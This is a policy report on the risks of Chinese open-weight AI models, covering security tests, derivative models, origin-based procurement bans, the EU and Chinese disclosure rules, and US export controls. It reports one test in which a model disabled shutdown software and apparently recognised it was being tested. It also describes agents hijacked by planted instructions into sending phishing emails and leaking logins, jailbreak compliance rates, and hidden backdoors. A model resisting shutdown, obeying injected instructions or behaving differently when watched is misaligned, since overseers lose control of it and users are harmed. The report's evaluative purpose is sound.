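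Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI also used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

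These results cover one developer at one time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (Z.ai). The model also withstood more rounds of tailored attacks than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American models. A buyer who had concluded in 2025 that Chinese models are easy to hijack would have been wrong about GLM-5.2.

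The finding on cost became outdated just as quickly. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. By May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI's security tests of GLM-5.2 also don't isolate the effect of the weights, let alone of the country they came from. CAISI ran the Chinese models' weights on its own servers but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their online services, with the filters around them switched on, so the tests compared bare models with models plus protective software. The results fairly show what a customer gets by downloading GLM-5.2 and adding nothing. CAISI notes that tests through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results.

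The 2025 evaluation may have had the same problem. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally. Three of the four American models were closed. Comparing Chinese and American open-weight models on the same servers, with the same filters or none, would better test whether origin matters. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", so it would be useful for someone with less at stake to repeat the evaluation.

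Bias depends heavily on the language and the subject. Ticong reports that V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for American models. In December 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI had changed its questions by then, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

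Just Security claims that CAISI has found this alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in both English and Chinese, but CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking contradict that. It was about as censored in Chinese as the older DeepSeek R1-0528, and less censored in English. The later trend is hard to check because CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no censorship results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee, asked the Commerce Department in August whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for this.

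A biased account of Tiananmen Square matters in a history course but hardly in a hospital discharge summary. Bias can also have less obvious effects. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If 20% of its programs normally had such flaws, up to 30% would have them after such a prompt. This could be an accidental side effect of training the model to avoid those subjects, but a tester who used only neutral prompts would miss it either way.

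A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 through DeepSeek's public service. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests that warned of a shutdown, but in only 2% when told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun added that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so these rates may not apply to normal use.

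Several evaluations measure a different danger: what attackers can do with a model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. These results matter to the hospital because it could be a target, but they are not a reason to remove WardNote, since attackers can download the same weights whatever the hospital runs.

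### Do derivatives inherit the flaws?

All these evaluations tested models as their developers released them, so they do not show how a derivative like Corvane Clinical would behave. Further training can remove some of a model's original behaviour. In a joint report with the House China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of computing. The report's claim that a renamed model carries "the original model's training and behavior" into other products is therefore too strong as a general statement.

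A flaw is probably more likely to survive fine-tuning if nobody knows about it. A developer who knows that a base model avoids certain subjects can train it to discuss them and measure the result, but can't do the same for a trigger they haven't found. Good behaviour may not carry over either, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals that the base model's developer built in. A good test result for Halden-8B therefore doesn't guarantee that WardNote would do well on the same test.

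To tell whether Corvane Clinical inherited a weakness, a tester needs a third model, made by fine-tuning an unrelated base on the same discharge letters. Suppose Halden-8B follows 40% of hidden instructions, Corvane Clinical 35% and the third model 10%. The weakness then probably came from Halden-8B. If the third model also followed 35%, the fine-tuning would be a more likely cause, and changing the base model would not help. Pellam's compressed version needs its own test, preferably inside WardNote with the permissions it has on the ward.

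### Is origin a sensible warning sign?

People who want to restrict models by origin argue that testing can't rule out hidden behaviour, so a buyer should consider who had the motive and opportunity to plant it. The House Homeland Security Committee says that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Just Security points to the American case against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. The Commerce Department judged the risk unacceptable regardless of how well the product worked, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services.

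Some numbers show why this argument has force. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a Chinese base model contains a backdoor and a 0.1% chance that an American one does. Suppose also that a round of tests would find one backdoor in ten and never raise a false alarm. If the Chinese model passes, its probability falls only to

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 0.9%

The American model's probability of having a backdoor falls to about 0.09%, so the Chinese model is still ten times as likely to have one. But this conclusion comes almost entirely from the two starting figures, which are invented, and the published evaluations do not provide real ones.

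Sparse documentation adds to the suspicion. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 model releases from nine large Chinese companies and found them for 31, or 3.6%, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Only nine of those had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis stresses that a missing result doesn't prove a missing test. Without a matching count for American companies, the figure also cannot show that Chinese ones are worse.

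The opposing case is that the publisher's country is a poor proxy for these risks. Judging models by country would exclude harmless uses, such as a self-hosted model that drafts canteen menus, and miss American products like NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B, whose weights descend from Chinese models. Tracing weights would catch AceReason but could miss a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers. Besides the original laboratory, an employee at Corvane or a stranger who uploads an altered copy of an American model could plant a backdoor. Just Security warns about Chinese models but proposes one testing standard for all models, American or foreign.

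Origin is most useful for deciding how much checking a model needs and what it should be allowed to do. Norvale can reasonably reject a base model for its control room on origin alone if a comparable one from a more trusted source exists, because a hidden fault could cut off power to a region and no available test could give enough reassurance. For canteen menus, the same rule would cost money and prevent almost no harm. In both cases, an American origin does not show that the model is safe.

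### Dependence on the next release

An operator could test a downloaded model thoroughly, host it securely and still depend on its developer for the next version. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the supplier's power comes from this dependence, since buyers can keep the weights they have forever but need new releases to stay competitive. The developer can stop publishing or change the licence. Kimi K3's licence already requires model-as-a-service companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Governments can also intervene. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models.

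Dependence also creates a security risk. If researchers discover a new way to hijack Halden-8B and Halden no longer publishes updates, Corvane has to fix the model on its own or switch to another one. Attackers' tools also keep improving. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploit development, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had come out a month earlier.

Sharma considers the dependence shallow for now, because a ministry that can retrain on an American model within a few months is still free to leave. The dependence deepens as fine-tuned models, software and staff skills accumulate around one model family. Southeast Asia's main regional models are built on both American and Chinese bases, which reduces the risk. Corvane could do something similar by keeping its discharge letters and tests in a form that works with any base model and occasionally repeating the fine-tuning on a second one. The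 hospital has neither the letters nor the weights, so it would have to require this in its contract with Pellam.

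## Which rules restrict models, or require disclosure, by origin?

Binding American rules on a model's origin apply mainly to government systems and contractors, and the strictest of them name only one developer, DeepSeek. The European Union requires documents from model developers regardless of their country. China requires public-facing AI services to use a registered model and display its name.

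| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | Who must comply | Are derivatives covered? | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the US defence act for 2026 | DeepSeek or a related company developed the AI | The Pentagon and its contractors | Unclear | None specified |
| US Homeland Security order 2026-01 | DeepSeek made the product, or another firm developed it using DeepSeek | Civilian agencies and many of their contractors | Yes, when agencies remove products | A "reasonable inquiry" by contractors |
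| US disclosure plan, not adopted | A company uses a Chinese model | US companies | Not settled | A statement on the company's website |
| EU AI Act | A developer puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | The developer, wherever it is based | Only after a very large modification | Technical documents |
| China's filing rules | A company offers generative AI to the public in China | The company offering the service | Yes, but under the derivative's own name | A security assessment and a displayed filing number |

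### Does Section 1532 cover an American fine-tune?

Congress passed the defence authorisation act for 2026 in December 2025. Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems, and it bars contractors from using such AI in their Pentagon work. The section, listed in the public database AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, defines the term as "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". The definition also includes AI from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from companies that High-Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of.

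NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B is a hard case for this definition because NVIDIA made it by further training a DeepSeek model. The argument for covering it is that a contractor who runs AceReason is running weights that DeepSeek trained and NVIDIA adjusted. If a little extra training and a new name were enough to escape the ban, anyone could easily escape it.

The wording favours the opposite answer. Congress wrote "developed by" rather than "derived from", and most people would say that NVIDIA developed AceReason. The word "successor" adds little, because a successor must also be developed by DeepSeek, and the word most naturally means DeepSeek's next model. Congress's 2018 ban on Huawei equipment was broader. It covered any system that used the equipment as a "substantial or essential component", and Section 1532 has no such phrase.

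The narrow reading therefore fits the ban's wording better, although the broad one fits its purpose. A contractor could avoid the uncertainty by choosing another model or asking for a waiver, which the Pentagon can grant for research, testing, military operations or mission-critical work. A quantised copy of a DeepSeek model is more clearly covered, because compressing a model hardly counts as developing one. A model that an American firm trained from scratch on DeepSeek's answers would probably fall outside the ban on either reading.

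Section 1532 only requires the Pentagon to "consider" guidance against other developers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so contractors may use Alibaba's Qwen under the section unless the Pentagon issues such guidance. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* makes the ban sound wider by describing a prohibition on AI from those countries generally, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) does much the same.

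Section 1532 doesn't specify how a contractor should show that a model is free of DeepSeek weights. Section 1513 of the same act may eventually fill this gap. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, including model weights, and then add that framework to its contract rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). The framework has to address supply-chain risks such as tampering, so the Pentagon could use it to demand a record of a model's ancestry.

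Section 6604 sets a separate ban for the intelligence agencies. According to AGORA's summary, it covers the DeepSeek "application" and any successor application or service. That wording fits DeepSeek's chatbot much better than a downloaded weight file.

### The order for civilian agencies

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used broader wording in Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed on 24 July 2026 and the department published in October. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the order's ban on buying names DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while its requirement to remove products also covers those that other companies "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

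An agency would almost certainly have to remove AceReason under that phrase. Read literally, the phrase could also cover a model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or even software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write code. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders with different definitions, and Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the civilian restrictions as broader. The Department of Agriculture therefore has a clearer duty to remove a DeepSeek derivative than the Pentagon does.

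Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's service rather than its weights. He cited servers in China, the personal data DeepSeek collects from account holders, and security holes in its iPhone app. A derivative running on an agency's own server has none of these problems. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that DHS also warned of biased and inaccurate answers, which downloaded weights could produce too.

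In Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), the law firm Wiley explains that contractors with the relevant contract clause must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used a covered DeepSeek product. They must report any they find within three business days.

The usual federal clause defines a reasonable inquiry as a search of information the contractor already has, and does not require an audit. Suppose Corvane had started from a DeepSeek model instead of Halden-8B and left the base-model field blank. Pellam could search all its records, find no mention of DeepSeek and honestly report nothing, while an agency kept using DeepSeek's weights. Pellam would also have little reason to run a weight comparison, since a match would create a duty to report.

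ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies could request exceptions within 60 days of the order. That period ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order. Agencies presumably received their copies in July, but a supplier that first heard of the order in October was too late to ask its customer to apply for an exception.

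CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names. Reuters reported in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. The order does not prohibit this use, although the concerns about Chinese law also apply to Alibaba.

### Older bans and unfinished bills

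Many agencies had blocked DeepSeek long before the order. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking it on 28 January 2025, and NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* lists the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department, Texas and Virginia among those with similar bans. New York and Tennessee also restrict its use by government staff.

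Agencies have mostly enforced these bans by blocking web addresses. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reports that the Department of Agriculture recorded one attempt to open DeepSeek after its block began, and that the Transportation Department had trouble blocking every address. Blocking addresses can keep employees off the chatbot, but it cannot detect a product like WardNote, which could run DeepSeek weights without contacting DeepSeek.

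Members of Congress proposed a broader rule, the No Adversarial AI Act, in June 2025. It would create a registry of AI systems from foreign adversaries and a way to remove systems from it. Agencies would then have more than one name to check, but the registry would not include derivatives unless someone traced and added them.

The defence act for 2027 was still unfinished in the autumn. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, but a Senate vote to open debate had failed eight days earlier, with 50 votes in favour of the 60 needed and 46 against, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House version with a Senate committee's draft. The House version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities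 in the Pentagon, which could help trace a faulty model if the reports named the base model it was built on.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has also added AI terms to its contracts. According to ExecutiveGov, these require contractors and subcontractors to protect government data that large language models process. Another bill, which advanced in Congress in early September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

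### The plan to make companies disclose Chinese models

The Trump administration has also considered a rule for private companies. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models (Hindustan Times, 18 November). The aim was to discourage their use without banning them. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

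Airbnb, one of the companies the plan would affect, replied that it relies "overwhelmingly" on American models and uses only a few Chinese ones. Even if that is accurate, a customer may not know which model answered a particular question. A useful disclosure would name the model, the task and the host.

The administration would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. If it classified them by publisher, Cursor could leave out Composer 2, although Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5. If it classified them by the origin of their weights, Cursor would have to disclose Composer 2, and a company using AceReason would have to disclose that model. If it also counted training on another model's answers, hardly any company could be sure that its statement was complete.

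### What the congressional inquiry recommended

In April, Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China, began an inquiry into American use of Chinese models. They received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere. Their final report, published on 20 November, has 12 recommendations.

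The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from government systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for such models and extend existing restrictions beyond DeepSeek, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They propose an AI bill of materials and a standard for establishing where a model came from, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Congress had enacted none of these proposals when the report came out.

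The chairmen mainly argue that waiting is expensive. Congress's intelligence committee warned about Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee expects models to be harder to remove than network equipment, because companies can copy, adapt and rename them.

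This comparison is a better argument for keeping records than for a ban. Replacing a model requires no new towers, and a company with good tests could do it in months, but only if it knows which products contain the model. The inquiry did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak.

Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". He argues that any model could have flaws that ordinary tests miss, and that companies should plan for them wherever a model was made. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the hashes of the model's files. Uren agrees with the chairmen that dependence is the larger danger and favours their proposal to fund American open-weight models.

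The two sides disagree more about who should bear the burden of uncertainty than about the facts. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an online service, so a ban would be expensive for a company that uses one of the affected models to sort customer complaints. The chairmen's case is much stronger for a control room like Norvale's.

### What the EU requires developers to tell their customers

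The EU's AI Act requires disclosure about models but has no list of suspect countries. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the provider of a general-purpose model to give firms that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. An annex sets the minimum, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of weights, licence and the origin of its training data. The annex does not mention a parent model, but a form in the EU's voluntary code of practice has an entry for one.

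If Halden publishes its weights, architecture and instructions under a free and open-source licence, it is exempt from preparing these documents, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that requires some commercial users to make a separate agreement does not count as free and open-source, so Kimi K3 would probably not be exempt.

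A firm that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one-third of the computing used to train the original. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments

If Halden trained its model's eight billion weights on 15 trillion fragments, it used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. If Corvane then fine-tuned the model on 300 million fragments of discharge letters, it used about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.002% as many. Corvane would have to train on about five trillion fragments to reach the threshold.

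By its own figures, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot had used for the base of Composer 2. That puts it above the EU's threshold, so it would count as a provider there, with duties limited to its own changes.

The threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it also exempts the people most likely to know which model a derivative was built from. Article 53 does not require Corvane to tell Pellam that it started from Halden-8B, so Pellam may have to get that information by contract.

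The Commission can demand documents and, since August 2026, fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Cursor handed over the weight files for Composer 2, a comparison could show that the model descends from Kimi K2.5. The Commission would still need training records to determine how much compute Cursor had used.

### China's filing and naming rules

China has regulated generative AI services for the public since August 2023. The provider of a service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provider applies through the regulator's provincial office and submits its assessment with material such as blocked keywords and test questions. If the national office approves, it publishes the service's name and filing number.

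An app that only sends requests to a filed model needs a lighter registration with the local office. By the end of 2024, the regulator counted 302 filed services and 105 registered apps. A notice from April 2024 requires apps to show the name and filing number of the model they use, in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

These rules can have an effect similar to a ban on foreign models, although they do not ban them by name. The technical standard that regulators used from February 2024 required companies building on someone else's foundation model to choose one that had been filed, so they could not meet it with a downloaded American model that nobody had filed.

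The displayed name helps users more than anything the American or European rules require, but it does not show which model another was built from. If a Chinese firm fine-tuned Qwen and filed the result under its own name, apps built on it could display that name without mentioning Qwen. The Chinese rules also exempt tools that a company does not offer to the public, so an internal hospital system might not display a model name at all.

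The regulator can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend services. In June 2025, it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse, whose targets included unfiled services. This is evidence of active enforcement, but the total combines several kinds of violation, and it isn't possible to tell from it how often officials check that an app runs the model it names. They could do so by comparing the app's answers with those of the filed model.

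### Which rules could tracing enforce?

Disclosure is the cheapest option, and it leaves buyers free to decide. A disclosure rule that applies only to Chinese models gives companies a reason not to find out which base model they use, because they have nothing to disclose if they don't know. Requiring every company to name its base model or write "unknown" would largely remove that incentive. It would also avoid arguments over what counts as Chinese and would help when someone finds a flaw in an American model. Investigators could reliably check a disclosure if they had access to both the model's weights and those of its true parent.

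Excluding models from government purchases is easier to enforce than regulating the whole market, because a government can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't open its files. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their weights, so an inspector could often compare the supplier's files with them. For a hosted service, the inspector would also need attestation to show that the server was running the inspected files. The exclusion should define derivatives by their weights, because if "developed using DeepSeek implementations" includes training on DeepSeek's answers, inspectors could rarely prove a violation with today's methods.

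Auditing suppliers on suspicion would make either rule more credible. Suppose 200 suppliers declare that their products contain no DeepSeek weights, and four of them are wrong. Auditing 20 at random has about a 35% chance of finding at least one of the four. If investigators first screened all 200 with a behavioural test that performed as well as Stemma did in its main trial, they would expect to flag three or four of the false declarations and about two honest suppliers. They could then audit five or six companies instead of 20. The test would do worse on products that refuse its questions or whose makers have disguised them, so investigators should also follow up tips and gaps in suppliers' records.

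Licensing would require a company to get permission before offering or using certain models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published its weights, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Licences for domestic use have the same limit. Cloud hosts and app stores are possible chokepoints because a few companies serve many customers. China already requires public-facing services to register. A licensing office would not know about a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own server.

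A general ban has the same weakness and would be much more disruptive. About 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and Uren points out that such billing data misses private use. The two chairmen did not propose a ban on all private use. Investigators could enforce such a ban against well-known hosts and products, but they could not find a renamed copy on a private server unless someone reported it or let them inspect the machine.

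## How have export controls treated chips, rented computing and weights?

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides when an export needs one, based on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The rules can still apply after the item leaves the country. If a company ships a controlled American chip to Malaysia, sending it on to China is a re-export, and handing it to another firm inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer. Either can need a new licence.

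The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes it will refuse some kinds of licence application, presumes it will approve others, and decides the rest case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. BIS can also return an application without acting on it. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, it did this with all of ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications to put 1.12 million NVIDIA H200 chips in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

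Since 2022, the US government has tried to control chips, then weights, then the use of hosted models, then rented computing. China has now drafted its own controls.

| Measure | What it controls | Threshold | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rules, October 2022 | Advanced chips for China | A chip's computing speed and, at first, its link speed | In force; BIS tightened them in 2023 |
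| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Unpublished weights, and chips worldwide | 10²⁶ training operations for weights | BIS never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026 |
| US directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreigners' access to two named models | None | Anthropic switched both models off for everyone |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chips in data centres that rent to Chinese and some other companies | 12 million TPP | In force since 19 November 2026 |
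| China's draft, October 2026 | Transfers of advanced AI technology abroad | 10²⁶ operations, two trillion weights, a top-ten ranking | Consultation closed on 15 November 2026 |

### Chips and the TPP measure

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts. A list of product names would have gone out of date with the next chip, so BIS set a limit on performance. It now calls its measure total processing performance, or TPP:

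TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Chip makers usually advertise the total number of operations, so TPP is usually the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts.

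The main limit was a TPP of 4,800. NVIDIA's A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just over the limit. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that also had fast connections to other chips, so NVIDIA made a version for China, the A800, with the same computing speed but slower connections. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and added a test of computing power relative to the chip's area.

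TPP is easy to calculate from a data sheet, but it leaves out some of what makes a chip useful. The H200 has the same TPP as the older H100 but much more memory, so it runs large models faster. TPP also doesn't measure how a buyer uses the chip, which could be for training a new model, running someone else's or forecasting the weather.

### A licence for unpublished weights

A trained model is a set of files that a company can send abroad without shipping any chips. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to control those files too. Its AI Diffusion Rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and created a new Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091, for model weights. An ECCN is the code under which BIS lists a controlled item.

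Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that export control 4E091 covered closed-weight models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Exporters would need a licence to send such weights to any country unless an exception applied. BIS would presume approval for close partners such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refusal for everyone else. The control also covered some models trained abroad in data centres that relied on controlled American chips.

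The control did not cover published weights, whatever their size. American export rules generally do not apply to published information. Halden-8B would have been exempt for two separate reasons. Halden had published it, and its training used 7.2 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the threshold.

Under this exclusion, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India, but could have published the same weights to the whole world without one. The rule still offered protection against a quiet transfer to the wrong customer, because the companies with the most powerful closed models make their money by keeping the weights private and would be unlikely to publish them just to avoid applying for a licence.

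Checking a model against this threshold, like the EU's, would have required the developer's training records. A small model distilled from a much larger one could also be very capable while staying below 10²⁶ operations.

BIS never put any of this into practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to meet most of the requirements, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies were unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded the rule and deleted 4E091 in November 2026, so the United States no longer has an export category for model weights.

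### Is using a hosted model an export?

On 12 June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations but not enforced, the Commerce Department sent a directive to a single company, Anthropic. According to Khawam, it required a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, so the directive would have covered a Canadian programmer on a work visa in San Francisco.

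Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because many foreigners live in the United States and employees of a dozen nationalities may use an American company's account. If the invented grid assistant GridDesk had run on Fable 5, Norvale's engineers would have lost access to it that day through no fault of its supplier. An operator that didn't know which model its assistant depended on would not have known why it stopped working.

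The shutdown was temporary, but lawyers still disagree about whether using a hosted model is an export. The customer receives only text, not the weights. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the seller sends the user no goods, software or technology. A hosted model looks much like that service.

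The government's best argument is that an answer can itself contain information worth controlling. A customer abroad who asks how to break into a power station's control system, and gets a method that works, has received technical information from the United States. However, this is a reason to control certain answers, and it does not explain why a translated letter or a cake recipe from the same model should need a licence. Commerce's approach makes more sense if officials thought that nobody could reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, so the only safe course was to restrict the whole model.

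### The rule on rented chips

The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but did not clearly stop them from renting those chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and that new data centres there rented computing time to companies in China.

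BIS filed an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later, with public comments to follow. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

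The rule classifies a customer by where it and its ultimate parent company are headquartered. A Singapore firm with a parent in Shenzhen counts as Chinese. Exporters must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exporters have to look beyond the direct customer. A British firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company can also trigger the licence requirement.

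The origin of the model doesn't affect whether the new data-centre control applies. If Airbnb rents a thousand chips in Malaysia to run Alibaba's Qwen, the control doesn't apply, because Airbnb is American. The control does apply if a company in Shanghai rents the same chips to run Meta's Llama. A data-centre operator can therefore comply without knowing which base model its customers use.

The operator must know roughly what some customers use the computing for. The rule exempts computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. According to ChinaTalk, this exemption could become important because of DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading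 short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance could say that it uses the chips to recommend videos, and BIS would have to find out whether it was also using them to train a language model.

Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), cites a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

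The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Johor bought its chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that were already renting above the threshold to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

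BIS applies a law about goods to a service by licensing the chip and treating the rental of its computing time as a change in what the chip is for. WilmerHale doubts that the law covers this. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it explicit power over this kind of access, which suggests it was not sure it already had that power. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but it has not become law.

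The 2023 BIS rules required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in China or Macau. BIS now says that this always included chips in a third country if a Chinese company used more than half of the data centre's computing, and it advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. A court might well be sceptical, because the 2023 text did not mention rented computing and many companies had built their business on the assumption that the rules did not cover it.

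China's foreign ministry called the new rule "economic coercion" and said it would take measures to protect Chinese interests, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

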